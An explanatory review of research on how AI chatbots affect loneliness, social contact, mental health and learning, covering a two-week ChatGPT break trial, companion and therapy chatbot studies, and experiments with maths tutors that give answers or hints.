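In their trial, Fang and colleagues told people to use ChatGPT every day for a month. Such a trial can show what a few weeks of new or extra use does, but not what years of use have already changed. Suppose Ruth used to ring her sister for recipes, but for the past two years has asked ChatGPT instead. Telling her to use it for five minutes a day would change very little, because she has already stopped ringing her sister. If she stops using it, researchers can see whether she starts ringing her sister again.

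There is also a practical reason to study people who stop using AI rather than people who start. Dora Zhao told Dolan (2026), in *A two-week break from ChatGPT reduces loneliness and boosts in-person socializing*, that AI assistants were already quite common when the team began planning. As fewer people remain who have never used one, trials that introduce people to AI will become harder to run, and their participants will be less typical.

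Economists had already used this method on social media. Allcott's *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* reports an experiment in which people deactivated Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm election. They spent more time with family and friends and more time watching television alone, and their wellbeing improved. Afterwards they used Facebook much less and valued it less.

Taking a break from a technology does not simply reverse the effects of adopting it. People can put off difficult tasks for two weeks, but not for a year. The people around them also still use chatbots, so if Ruth asks her sister about gravy, her sister might tell her to ask ChatGPT.

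### What changed

Participants had held a ChatGPT account for at least a month and used it for at least 15 minutes a day. Productivity was the most frequent use for 84.4% of them, and relationships and personal reflection made up 3.2% of the topics in the conversations they shared. But four-fifths had used AI socially at least once, so losing occasional company or comfort could explain part of the results.

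The researchers randomly assigned 306 people to go without AI assistants for two weeks and 319 to do so for one day. Giving the comparison group a short break made the purpose of the study harder to guess. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services and checked each person's ChatGPT account for messages sent from any device. The researchers relied on what people told them about using other assistants on their phones. Of the people in the two-week group who finished, 81% kept to the break completely.

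The table shows how much more the two-week group changed than the one-day group, in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Effect of the longer break | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | −0.10 | Yes |
| Social support | +0.10 | Yes |
| In-person interactions | +0.18 | Yes |
| Satisfaction with social interactions | +0.14 | No |
| Daily time spent socialising | +0.13 | No, but the gap grew over the two weeks |
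| Daily time spent working | −0.05 | No |

An effect of 0.10 is tiny for any one person. If you picked one person at random from each group, the one from the one-day group would be lonelier about 53% of the time. The estimate is also imprecise. As Dolan notes, the researchers designed the trial to detect effects of 0.30 or more. Surveying people up to five times made the trial more sensitive, but the published p-value (0.028) still implies a 95% confidence interval from about 0.01 to 0.19, so the true effect could be negligible or nearly twice the estimate.

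The break had no significant effect on participants' average mood or general wellbeing. If many of them had been emotionally dependent on ChatGPT, their mood should have got worse.

Two weeks after access returned, the difference in loneliness was 0.16, with a confidence interval from about 0.03 to 0.30. That interval is too wide to be good evidence that the effect had grown. People in the two-week group also felt more competent and more in control of their lives than the others, by 0.18 standard deviations each. Neither difference had been significant at the end of the break. Perhaps people needed time to appreciate what they had managed without help, but the researchers had not predicted this delay, and the finding needs to be replicated.

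### Older accounts and longer days

The break reduced loneliness more among people who had held their accounts for longer. Their daily time with AI before the break made no detectable difference to this effect.

The result for account age is fairly large. If the published coefficient (−0.109) applies to each standard deviation of account age, the break reduced loneliness by about 0.21 among people whose accounts were one standard deviation older than average. Among people whose accounts were newer than average by the same amount, it did almost nothing:

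- older accounts: −0.10 − 0.11 = −0.21
- newer accounts: −0.10 + 0.11 = +0.01

Zhao and colleagues suggest that an assistant becomes part of a person's routines over the years, so removing it changes more of their day. This is plausible, though time spent with the assistant may not show how much it has changed a routine. Someone can spend two hours a day using ChatGPT to debug code that no colleague would have looked at, while someone else spends fifteen minutes on questions they used to ask at lunch. But account age wasn't randomly assigned. People who signed up early may have different jobs or friendships from those who joined last winter, and might have responded differently to any change in routine.

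### How practical help displaces contact

In principle, a practical assistant could make people more sociable. Someone who finishes a report early with its help has time to go for a drink. But the assistant could also replace a colleague who would have helped with the report and might have mentioned a new baby or suggested lunch. Even brief exchanges like these help people feel that they belong.

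After the break, the two-week group described in their own words how their social lives had changed. About as many reported improvement (41.5%) as reported little or no change (42.3%), while 8.8% described worse or mixed interactions. The researchers used a language model to sort the answers into themes:

| What participants described | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Seeking more interaction, such as longer conversations | 18.8% |
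| More free time or fewer distractions | 9.2% |
| Feeling more present or genuine in conversation | 8.5% |
| Asking people for help or interaction they would have sought from AI | 7.7% |

The last row is the most direct evidence of displacement through practical tasks. It includes people who asked relatives for recipes or brainstormed with colleagues, but it represents only about 20 of the 263 people who finished the two-week break (7.7%). Others may have done the same without mentioning it, since the question was open-ended. But more answers described a general effort to be sociable, which might just be what people do when they have agreed to change a habit for two weeks.

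Other research makes it more believable that people who use AI ask their colleagues fewer questions. In *AI-Induced Social Erosion* (Chow, Deng and colleagues, 2026), 248 American office workers imagined doing various tasks with or without AI and rated how much they would seek and use a colleague's feedback. Imagining AI use lowered the ratings by 0.24 points on a scale from 1 to 5. The drop was largest for brainstorming (0.41 points) and was not significant for looking up facts (0.12), where participants often saw little reason to bother a colleague anyway. AI may therefore displace mainly the more interesting conversations. However, these were intentions in imagined situations, and all the participants already used AI at work several times a week.

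The same experiment suggests that the effect depends on how people use the tool. Participants were 0.31 points more willing to involve a colleague when they had used AI in a workspace that colleagues could see. Some said they would not have to explain the problem from scratch to a colleague who could read the conversation.

Relying on a chatbot out of habit can also make it feel harder to ask people for help. In *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026), ten frequent users in South Korea kept diaries during four working days without language models. They saw asking for help as a burden on others. One worried about seeming like a "finger prince" or "finger princess", Korean slang for someone who asks others things they could easily search for. But when the break pushed people to ask anyway, two found human help more useful than a chatbot's. The reluctance to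 ask resembles the path dependence that Shi and colleagues describe for personal problems.

In the American trial, Zhao and colleagues estimated how much of the fall in loneliness came from changes in participants' social lives. They measured socialising one week into the break and loneliness at the end, which is better than measuring both at once, as the study of the sycophantic chatbot did. The estimated indirect effect was −0.025 through time spent socialising and −0.054 through satisfaction with it, so the quality of socialising may have mattered more than the amount. But the researchers did not randomly assign either, so other factors could explain the link.

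Working hours did not change, but The Jerusalem Post's *Taking a two-week break from ChatGPT reduces loneliness in users, study shows* points out that the study did not establish whether the amount or quality of work did. The Korean participants postponed tasks and accepted lower standards in their writing. If the Americans also postponed tasks, that may account for some of their extra time with friends.

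### Who agreed to stop

Everyone in the trial was willing to give up AI for $40 a week, or about $170 a month, so the trial may have excluded users who would want more. In *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) asked 1,908 American users in March 2026 whether they would give up AI tools for a month for a sum between $1 and $500. They estimated that half would do it for $11.40, but 12% of respondents refused even $500. If refusals fall smoothly as the offer rises, perhaps a fifth would refuse $170. The share was probably higher among the daily users whom the trial set out to recruit, because frequent users wanted the most money.

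People may refuse to take part because AI is valuable to their work, not because they are dependent on it. But anyone who panics at the thought of losing their chatbot is unlikely to have joined. In the Korean study, one student said she would not have taken part if she'd had a coding assignment that week. So the American results are weak evidence about how a break would affect the most dependent users. Their time with other people might increase more than it did for the participants, or they might just be miserable for two weeks.

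Participants also knew which group they were in. Those who accepted $80 to avoid ChatGPT for two weeks may have guessed that the researchers expected a benefit, and reported one. The lack of a clear effect on mood counts somewhat against this explanation, since participants trying to please the researchers would probably have reported feeling happier too. But they might have expected a break from screens to improve their social lives in particular.

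Dropout is a further concern. Only 74.3% of the one-day group completed the survey at the end of the break, compared with 85.9% of the two-week group, whose members had far more money at stake. If the one-day group had stayed at the same rate as the two-week group, about 13.5% of its finishers would have been people who in fact left. For their absence to create the whole effect on loneliness, their loneliness would have to have fallen further than that of the people who stayed by about

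0.10 ÷ 0.135 ≈ 0.7 standard deviations

That gap is large, so uneven dropout could explain part of the result but probably not all of it. The researchers corrected for dropout and got similar estimates. About three in ten of the original participants were missing by the follow-up, which makes the lasting effect less certain than the immediate one.

It is also unclear whether people went on using AI less. At the follow-up, the two-week group reported spending less time with it than the one-day group (by 0.43 standard deviations). But among the 326 people who shared their ChatGPT usage records, the two groups did not differ significantly in messages, sessions or time. People may have cut back on other assistants, or overestimated how much they had changed. The Facebook experiment, by contrast, found a large and lasting drop in use.

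If ChatGPT use did return to normal, the lasting fall in loneliness needs another explanation. The break may have restarted some friendships, which then continued after people resumed using ChatGPT. Or people who remembered the break as good for them may have answered the loneliness questions more positively.

### Reliance that nobody notices

If Ruth had joined the trial, she might have scored close to the minimum on a dependence questionnaire, because she does not feel that she needs ChatGPT for recipes and would not be upset to lose it. She might also pass the test in Claude's constitution, which is whether a person would, on reflection, endorse their reliance. Getting a recipe in ten seconds is convenient, and it spares her sister an interruption.

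But Ruth would be judging each request separately. She never decided to speak to her sister half as often, and she may not connect the quieter evenings with where she gets her recipes, in which case she can't weigh one against the other. A break could give her some of the missing information, as it seems to have done for the Facebook users who valued the site less afterwards. But a break would be poor evidence on its own, because one person's loneliness varies from week to week by much more than 0.10 standard deviations.

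Zhao and colleagues consider giving up AI neither practical nor desirable for most people. They instead want companies to design assistants that support contact between people. For example, an assistant could offer its own answer and also help someone prepare questions for a colleague who knows the project. Doing this every time would be unwelcome, since people often turn to a chatbot because they don't want to ask anyone.

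Any such design would also affect the people who get the questions. Colleagues lose time to interruptions, and some would welcome fewer. Ruth's sister might be relieved that the calls about gravy have stopped, or she might miss them more than Ruth does. The trial surveyed only the people who gave up their assistants, not the friends and relatives they turned to instead.

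## Chatbots built to support people: what trials found

Most people in the ChatGPT break had used the assistant for practical tasks. Other trials have tested chatbots meant to make people feel better, including companions, a depression treatment program and a wellbeing app for students. Fifteen minutes with a caring chatbot makes people feel less lonely, but little of that relief seems to last until the next day. In trials of chatbots designed as treatment, improvements have lasted for weeks. Few of these trials tested for dependence, so they are better evidence that such chatbots help than that people can easily stop using them.

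### Fifteen minutes of company

De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024), in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, describe a series of experiments on short conversations. In April 2023 they randomly assigned people to spend 15 minutes in one of five ways. The chatbot used a version of GPT-3 instructed to be a creative, talkative companion. Participants rated their loneliness from 0 to 100 before and after.

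| Activity | People analysed | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 54 | 33.5 | 26.8 |
| Chatbot that people believed was a person | 32 | 42.7 | 32.8 |
| Another participant | 46 | 38.4 | 31.3 |
| YouTube | 37 | 31.9 | 28.8 |
| Nothing | 58 | 41.2 | 46.1 |

Loneliness fell significantly after all three kinds of conversation but not after YouTube. De Freitas and colleagues conclude that the chatbot did as well as a person. The experiment was too small to establish this, because a comparison of 54 people with 46 would usually miss any difference below about 0.56 standard deviations. The researchers also excluded 305 of their 601 recruits for failing a comprehension check, which may help explain why the groups started at such different levels. Including people who failed the check did not change the direction of the results.

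A larger experiment in May 2024 shows more clearly what caused the relief. Researchers assigned 1,381 people to one of three chatbots, all running on GPT-4 but with different instructions. Loneliness fell by 8.7 points with a caring companion and by 2.1 points with a formal assistant that offered no emotional responses, a difference of 0.38 standard deviations. It did not change significantly with a chatbot that could only help with grammar, arithmetic and converting units.

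People also felt much better heard by the companion than by the assistant (70.6 against 24.9 out of 100). In the researchers' mediation analysis, each extra point of feeling heard went with about 0.13 points more relief:

(70.6 − 24.9) × 0.133 ≈ 6.1 points

That would account for most of the 6.6-point difference between the two chatbots. But as in the study of the sycophantic chatbot, random assignment doesn't establish that feeling heard made people less lonely.

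Asking people how lonely they are both before and after a chat could also prompt them to report an improvement. De Freitas and colleagues therefore asked another 713 people only afterwards. Those who had talked to the caring chatbot scored 25.6 for loneliness and those with the very limited one scored 36.9, a difference of 0.40 standard deviations. The journal version, *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026), adds evidence that neither distraction nor talking about oneself explains the whole effect. According to Sasin's *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, a business school's summary of the research, the chatbot did better than YouTube or writing a journal, and the loneliest people benefited most. Some of that last result may be a statistical artefact, since people with extreme scores tend to score closer to the average the second time, whatever they do in between.

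### What remains the next day

In April 2024 De Freitas and colleagues extended the experiment to a week. 314 people completed a week of talking for 15 minutes a day to a GPT-4 companion that remembered what they had told it. Another 362 people only answered the loneliness questions once a day. A conversation lowered loneliness by 5.9 points on average, or 0.20 standard deviations. The drop was largest on the first day and stayed roughly constant for the rest of the week.

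But the benefit did not build up either, and one day's conversation seems to have made no difference to how lonely people were when they came back the next day. The published coefficients imply that people's loneliness before each day's conversation fell by about 1.35 points a day over the week. In the group without a chatbot, it fell by 1.42 points a day, perhaps because the researchers' regular questions made people feel they were getting a little attention.

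The 2026 version of the abstract describes this result more carefully than the 2024 version. The earlier abstract reports that the companion reduces loneliness over the course of a week, while the later one refers to momentary reductions after use. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026), a review of the field, also describes the relief as short-lived.

Suppose Ruth's loneliness score is 37 every evening before she opens the chatbot and 31 when she closes it. Her evening is better than it would have been otherwise, which is a real benefit if she has nobody to call. But her score is back at 37 the next evening, so she has the same reason to open the chatbot again. This pattern could be a pleasant routine or the early stages of dependence, and a week is too short to tell which.

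### Texting a stranger for two weeks

Elizabeth Dunn's laboratory at the University of British Columbia (UBC), which also worked on the four-country survey, compared a chatbot with human company over a longer period. Ruo-Ning Li led the trial of 296 first-semester students, which UBC describes in *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*. Every day for two weeks, some students texted a randomly chosen fellow student and others texted Sam, a chatbot designed as an ideal supportive friend. A third group wrote one sentence a day in a journal.

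Only the students who texted another person were less lonely at the end. Those who texted Sam did no better than those who kept the journal, although the chatbot did reduce their negative mood. Sam may have had a benefit too small to detect, since with about 99 students per group, a simple comparison would usually reveal only differences of about 0.4 standard deviations or more. The result is still consistent with the week-long experiment. De Freitas and colleagues found relief just after a conversation, while Li's team asked about loneliness at the end of two weeks, when relief from any one chat would have had time to fade.

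The researchers favor the explanation that students could look after a human partner. Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners did, but students were more likely to return empathy to a person. Li thinks that caring for someone else makes people feel that they matter. The message logs are consistent with this explanation, but the trial did not vary how much care students could give. Students may simply have had no reason to console Sam, since a program does not take exams.

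A fellow student can also become a friend. According to Petrova (2026), in *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness*, a third of the human group exchanged contact details at the end. Psychologists define loneliness as a gap between the connections people want and those they have. A new acquaintance narrows that gap, while a chatbot can only make it less painful for a while.

Two features of the design may have favoured the human partners. The pairs met briefly in person before they began texting, and De Freitas notes that it is unclear whether Sam remembered earlier conversations. The meeting could matter a good deal, because students may then have recognised each other on campus. In the 15-minute experiment, where strangers met only online, talking to a person or a chatbot had similar effects. Memory seems a less likely explanation, because it made little difference in the trial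 by Kirk and colleagues.

Petrova reports that most of the students were not very lonely at the start. This left both groups equally little room to improve, so it cannot explain why only one did. It does limit how far the result applies to isolated people. Dunn points out that students have many chances to meet others and that a chatbot might be more valuable to an elderly person who has few. The trial also supplied each student with a willing partner, which many people who turn to chatbots lack.

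### Replika against word games

Guingrich and Graziano asked 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika, a commercial companion chatbot, or playing word games such as Wordle. Both activities involved typing alone on a device and offered rewards and something new each day. Participants sent screenshots to prove they had done the activity. The main analyses cover the 155 people who finished, 78 with the chatbot and 77 with the games.

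The two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health or the effects they thought the activity had on their relationships. They differed only in how much they wanted company, support or someone to talk to at that moment. On a scale from 1 to 5, the chatbot group averaged 1.95 after a week and the games group averaged 1.46. The gap was similar after two weeks but no longer significant on the last day.

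Guingrich and Graziano interpret this as a greater desire to connect with other people. If so, Replika may have encouraged people to seek company. But people could equally have agreed that "I want or need company right now" because the chatbot had left them feeling that they lacked company. This is also one of about 18 comparisons between the groups, so one chance finding would be unsurprising, though the first-week difference was larger than chance would often produce.

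The averages may conceal differences between people who saw Replika as a kind of person and those who saw it as software. Participants rated whether it could feel love or fear, whether it was conscious and how human it seemed. Those who had wanted company more at the start tended to see it as more humanlike, and those who saw it as more humanlike reported that it had affected their relationships more. That gives an indirect effect of

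0.54 × 0.30 ≈ 0.16

This was over half of the total association (0.29) between wanting company and reporting an impact. The impact score ignored direction, so a very harmful effect and a very helpful one counted the same. A separate analysis found that people who saw Replika as more humanlike mostly thought it had helped.

Participants' social health scores, however, were unrelated to how humanlike they found Replika. These scores came from questions about friendships and activities that didn't mention the chatbot. Participants who felt they were talking to someone may have believed that it improved their relationships when little had changed. Some people may also give higher ratings to everything. Even in the games group, those who attributed more of a mind to the word games reported a larger impact on their social lives. The mediation analysis therefore helps explain who believes a chatbot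 has affected them, but it is weak evidence about who is actually affected.

### What people did when the trial ended

Four weeks later, Guingrich and Graziano asked participants whether they had continued with their activity, and 65 people from each group replied.

| | Replika | Word games |
|---|---|---|
| Continued at all after the trial | 14 (22%) | 40 (62%) |
| Still doing it at the follow-up | 6 (9%) | 26 (40%) |

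This is the most direct evidence in any of these trials against the idea that companion chatbots are unusually habit-forming. Kirk and colleagues asked only whether people intended to seek AI companionship, whereas these participants reported what they had done once they were no longer being paid. The UBC trial points the same way. In the week after it ended, the share of students who kept texting their human partner was more than twice the share who kept texting Sam, according to Metko's summary in the newsletter BrainPost. A larger share kept texting Sam than kept using the journal.

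Three weeks of daily use was evidently not enough to hook most people. But a computer had assigned these participants to Replika, and people who download a companion because they are lonely may respond differently. Rare cases would also be easy to miss. If 2% of new users became dependent, the chance that a group of 65 would contain none of them is

0.98⁶⁵ ≈ 0.27

Continued use does not show dependence either, and Guingrich and Graziano did not include a scale for it. They cite a five-week study by Chandra and colleagues (2025), in which 89 people were encouraged to use general chatbots socially for ten minutes a day. Those people became more attached to the chatbots but not more dependent on them. De Freitas argues that attachment can be beneficial, and that the aim should be to prevent its harmful forms, such as those that companies encourage with guilt-inducing farewells.

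### A chatbot as treatment

Researchers at Dartmouth College have been developing a chatbot called Therabot since 2019. They trained it on dialogues based on cognitive behavioural therapy, which teaches people to notice and change unhelpful thoughts and habits. In *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau tested it with 210 adults who had depression or generalised anxiety, or were at high risk of an eating disorder. About half used Therabot and the rest went on a waiting list. The app prompted users to talk every day for four weeks, and they could keep using it without prompts for another four.

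Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reports that depression symptoms fell by an average of 51% among Therabot users, anxiety symptoms by 31%, and concerns about weight and body image by 19%. These figures compare people with their own starting scores, so they include any improvement that would have happened anyway. People often join a trial when they feel particularly bad, and some recover without treatment. Therabot users also improved significantly more than people on the waiting list at four and eight weeks, which is better evidence that the chatbot helped.

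Nicholas Jacobson, the senior author, considers the results comparable to those of the best outpatient therapy. No group in the trial saw a therapist, so this comparison depends on other studies with different patients. Being on a waiting list may also discourage people from seeking help elsewhere, which would make any treatment look better. Heinz and colleagues call for trials that compare Therabot with an alternative treatment.

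On average, people used Therabot on 24 days for a total of 6.18 hours, or about 15 minutes on each day they used it. That is three times the five minutes a day required in the ChatGPT trial. Therabot users often started conversations themselves and used the chatbot more at difficult times, such as the middle of the night. Jacobson was surprised that people treated the software almost like a friend.

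The **therapeutic alliance** is the trust and cooperation between a patient and a therapist, and it tends to be stronger in therapy that works. Therabot users gave it an average alliance score of 3.59, similar to the scores that patients give human therapists. But users may give a score this high without having much of a relationship with the chatbot. *Evaluating the Therapeutic Alliance With a Free-Text CBT Conversational Agent (Wysa)* (Beatty, Malik and colleagues, 2022) reported an average of 3.64 among people who had installed Wysa, a much simpler chatbot, within the previous five days. Some of the researchers worked for the company that makes Wysa.

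Trust in a therapist, unlike dependence, is meant to help a patient do the exercises, improve and eventually stop coming. A user who confides in Therabot at two in the morning might be practising a way to calm down or losing the ability to get through a night without it, and their alliance score could be the same in both cases. Heinz and colleagues list symptoms, alliance, engagement and satisfaction as outcomes, but no measure of dependence.

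The improvement persisted through the last four weeks of the trial, after the daily prompts stopped. But everyone still had access to Therabot, so this is only partial evidence that the improvement would last without it. To test that, the researchers would have had to remove access.

During the trial, staff stepped in 15 times over safety concerns, such as expressions of suicidal thoughts, and corrected inappropriate replies 13 times, so the results apply to Therabot under close supervision. According to Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026), Therabot was in beta testing by July 2026, further trials were finishing or about to begin, and Jacobson and Heinz had founded a company to bring it to patients.

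A larger trial has since compared an AI program with therapy, which the Therabot trial did not do. Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues (2026), in *Attachment, loneliness, and social support as moderators*, assigned 977 university students to an AI program, group therapy or a waiting list for 12 weeks. The AI program reduced anxiety and improved wellbeing more than group therapy did, and both advantages were still present three months later. This is the best evidence so far of lasting benefit, but its strength depends on whether students were still talking to the chatbot during those three months. If the gains lasted without it, that would suggest students had learned something. If the gains depended on continued use, they would be closer to the daily relief that De Freitas and colleagues found.

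Students' bond with the chatbot seems to have contributed to their improvement. In a *JAMA Network Open* trial of the same length, also led by Shoshani, students who felt a stronger alliance with the chatbot used it more and, through that use, improved more, according to ReachMD's *Conversational AI Agent Eases Psychiatric Symptoms In Randomized Trial* (2026). But students may have warmed to the chatbot because they were already getting better. The investigators think such chatbots are best used alongside other care or as an early step, Psychiatric News' *Conversational AI May Help Reduce Anxiety in Young Adults* reports.

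### An app that suggests talking to people

Flourish is a wellbeing app designed to encourage users to connect with other people. Its chatbot, Sunnie, ran on GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini at the time of the trial. After a short conversation about how a user feels, Sunnie suggests an activity, such as paying a friend a compliment, going for a walk or writing down three good things. If a user said she was lonely, it might suggest thanking her sister for something.

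In *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave the app to about half of 486 American students for six weeks in autumn 2024 and asked them to use it at least twice a week. The rest waited for access. By the end, students with the app reported more positive feelings, by 0.33 standard deviations. Their loneliness had fallen slightly faster than the other students', and their sense of belonging had grown. Depression, anxiety and stress did not change significantly.

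These results are encouraging but fragile. The researchers had eight main outcomes, and six passed the usual 5% threshold, with p-values between 0.02 and 0.04. None would pass the simplest correction for multiple tests, which would require a p-value below

0.05 ÷ 8 ≈ 0.006

Six outcomes are still unlikely to all favour the app by chance alone, unless they largely measure the same thing. For example, a student in a good mood may well report both more belonging and less loneliness. Students also knew whether they had the app. Two of the six authors work for the company that makes it and sit on its board. De Freitas, who led the loneliness experiments, advises the company and owns shares in it.

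The students used Flourish lightly, for an estimated 5 to 20 minutes a week. The paper gives an average of 3.49 days a week, but its fortnightly counts work out to about 2.6. Only 43% used it at least twice a week throughout. Dependence was unlikely at that level of use, and the researchers did not include a scale to measure it.

Flourish also has features that could work against its aim, including badges, a count of how many times people have used it and daily reminders. The same screen can show a reminder to thank a friend and a streak that rewards opening the app. Cachia and colleagues suspect that the suggestions to contact people explain the social benefits. But only 10% of students mentioned social wellbeing when asked what using the app was like, and the trial compared the whole app with nothing, so it cannot show which part helped.

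### Which design choices have researchers tested?

The most obvious way a chatbot could support people without making them dependent is to give the support a clear end. In *Delivering Cognitive Behavior Therapy to Young Adults With Symptoms of Depression*, Fitzpatrick, Darcy and Vierhile (2017) gave students a course of up to 20 sessions over two weeks with Woebot, an early therapy chatbot. Someone who finishes a course knows they are done, whereas a conversation with Replika has no set end.

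Another is to teach skills that people can use on their own. Ruth might learn to notice when she thinks "my sister is avoiding me" and to look for other explanations, such as a busy week at work. Once she can do this by herself, she no longer needs to open an app. Therapy chatbots are designed to teach such skills, and there is fairly good evidence that they help with depression. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression*, a meta-analysis, combined ten studies with 1,301 participants and found that CBT chatbots reduced depression by 0.40 standard deviations, though results varied widely between studies. Eight studies of anxiety showed almost no effect (0.03).

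The table shows how researchers have tested these choices, together with a caring manner.

| Design choice | Example | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Caring manner | De Freitas and colleagues' companion | The same model with formal instructions |
| Set course | Woebot | Information about depression |
| Skills to practise | Therabot | Waiting list |
| Suggestions to contact people | Flourish | Waiting list |

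Only the trial in the first row isolates the design choice. The others tested whole products, so a good result could come from the skills, the warmth or the feeling of doing something about a problem. Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, made a more informative comparison by randomly assigning 185 adults to a chatbot based on solution-focused therapy, to ChatGPT or to neither. With about 60 people per group, the trial could reliably detect only differences of half a standard deviation or more. It measured depression, anxiety and wellbeing, so it does not address whether structure prevents dependence.

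A single trial could test all three of the safeguards. Researchers would build eight versions of one chatbot, covering every combination of a set course or none, skills or none, and suggestions to contact people or none. Half the participants would have each feature, so everyone would count towards every comparison. To detect an effect of 0.2 on a dependence scale, each half would need about

2 × (2.8 ÷ 0.2)² = 392 people

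That makes 784 participants, fewer than in the ChatGPT trial. After six weeks, the researchers would switch off all eight versions for two weeks to see who was distressed, who still used what they had learned, and whether people like Ruth had begun to call their sisters.

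## A maths tutor that gives answers and one that gives hints

Unlike a good therapy chatbot, which leaves people with skills they can use on their own, a chatbot that solves problems on request can leave them with fewer skills. They may then keep returning to it without feeling any affection for it. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, gave nearly a thousand students at a Turkish high school one of two GPT-4 maths tutors or no AI. Students whose tutor gave answers did better in practice than those without AI, but worse in the exam that followed. Students whose tutor gave hints avoided this loss, but did no better in the exam than students with only a textbook.

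### Practice with help, then an exam without it

The trial ran in autumn 2023 with about fifty classes in grades 9 to 11. The school places students in ordinary classes at random, and the researchers assigned each class to one condition for four 90-minute sessions. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, and students worked through practice problems and then sat an exam without books or laptops. Every exam problem closely resembled one they had practised.

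The conditions differed only during practice. One group had their textbook and notes. A second had "GPT Base", a chat window much like ChatGPT, in which the model was instructed to help the student solve the problem. The third had "GPT Tutor", which used the same model and window, but its instructions also included the correct solution and a list of common mistakes, both written by teachers, and told the model to give hints and never the full answer.

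The table gives scores out of 100, adding the estimated effect of each tutor to the textbook group's average.

| | Practice | Exam without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook and notes | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| GPT Base | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| GPT Tutor | 64.5 | 31.7 |

The 5.4-point drop with GPT Base is the 17% loss that news reports usually quote (5.4 ÷ 32.1). It equals about 0.2 standard deviations, which is a small effect by the usual rule of thumb, though it came from a few hours of practice. The figure depends on adjustments for earlier grades, teachers and graders. The simpler comparison of averages that Bastani and colleagues registered in advance gives a loss of 3.5 points, or about 11%.

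### What copying leaves out

One practice problem asked for the line through the point (−2, 3) that is parallel to 2x − 3y + 5 = 0. A student has to work out the slope of the given line (2/3), remember that parallel lines have the same slope, and put the slope and the point together:

y − 3 = (2/3)(x + 2)

This simplifies to 2x − 3y + 13 = 0. A student who copies the answer from a chatbot has done none of the work. If the exam then asks for the line through (1, 4) parallel to 3x − y + 2 = 0, that student has to start from scratch, while a classmate who struggled through the first problem has a method. On the next homework sheet, the chatbot will save the student who copied more effort than it saves the classmate, so that student has more reason to use it.

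Students most often asked GPT Base, "What is the answer?" Practice scores counted towards their grades, so copying answers helped them in the short run.

The loss does not seem to have come from GPT-4 teaching students its mistakes, although it got only 51% right when the researchers asked it for the answers. Students did not do detectably worse on an exam problem when GPT-4 had tended to use a wrong method on the matching practice problem. They also seemed no better at catching its slips in arithmetic than its errors of method, though they knew arithmetic best. Both results suggest that they were copying without reading closely.

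GPT-4's errors may still have contributed to the loss. In the same analysis, the estimated exam loss on a problem that GPT-4 always got right is 3.5 points, compared with 5.4 overall, and is no longer statistically significant. A more accurate model might therefore do less harm, or it might do more if students had even less reason to check its work.

### What the hints changed

When a student asked for the answer to the problem about parallel lines, GPT Tutor typically asked what the student had tried. If the student had made no progress, its instructions were to ask what they knew about the slopes of parallel lines. Students sent more messages to GPT Tutor than to GPT Base and spent 13% more time with it. By the fourth session, GPT Tutor users most often opened with an attempted answer.

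The hints prevented a loss in exam scores but did not raise them. GPT Tutor users scored 0.4 points below the textbook group, with a 95% confidence interval from about −2.9 to +2.1, so any benefit was probably smaller than 0.08 standard deviations. Their practice scores were more than double those of the textbook group, but almost none of that advantage remained when they worked without the tutor. The textbook group had also done their own thinking during practice, though with less success.

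The two tutors differed in accuracy as well as in what they would reveal. Testing a third tutor that had the correct solutions and gave them on request would have shown how much of the benefit came from withholding answers.

### Why students did not notice

After each exam, students rated how much they had learned and how well they had done. GPT Base users did worse than the textbook group but did not think they had done worse or learned less. GPT Tutor users thought they had done better than the textbook group, but they had not.

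Practice probably misled them. Each step of a worked solution seems obvious to a student following it, and it is easy to mistake this for being able to produce the steps. GPT Base users had also just scored 42 in practice where they might have scored 28 without it, and they couldn't tell from the session how much of that score was their own. Nor could they know how they would have done on the exam after an hour with the textbook instead.

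The survey also asked how many minutes of exam time students would give up to have the AI's help. GPT Base users offered about 2.2 minutes more than the textbook group, and GPT Tutor users offered 3.7 more. This is the trial's closest measure of reliance, and it did not match the loss of skill, since GPT Tutor users offered the most but had lost none. The textbook group was asked about ChatGPT instead of a tool they had just used, so familiarity could explain part of the difference.

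### Giving up sooner

GPT-4 is several generations old, and newer models rarely fail at school maths. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments using GPT-5 with 1,222 American adults. Participants worked on fraction or reading problems for 10 to 15 minutes. Some had an assistant that already had each problem's solution and would provide it on request, which comes close to the missing third tutor. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and set three more problems, which participants could skip.

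| Experiment | Solved: after AI / no AI | Skipped: after AI / no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 57% / 74% | 20% / 11% |
| Fractions, improved design | 71% / 77% | 10% / 7% (not significant) |
| Reading | 76% / 89% | 8% / 1% |

The first experiment exaggerates the harm because the researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems. This removed 26% of the group without AI but only 3% of the group with it, since the assistant could get a weak student past the threshold. The second experiment used a test beforehand instead, and the gap in problems solved fell from 17 percentage points to 6, equivalent to 18 in every 100 people solving one fewer of the three problems. This smaller gap, 0.20 standard deviations, is about the size of the loss in Turkey, so accurate answers do not seem to prevent the harm.

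The results on persistence are less certain. Participants' pay did not depend on correct answers, so they lost nothing by skipping problems, and the experiments measured whether they would make an effort for its own sake. A student in an exam might not give up so easily. Some participants may also have skipped problems because they were annoyed to lose the assistant.

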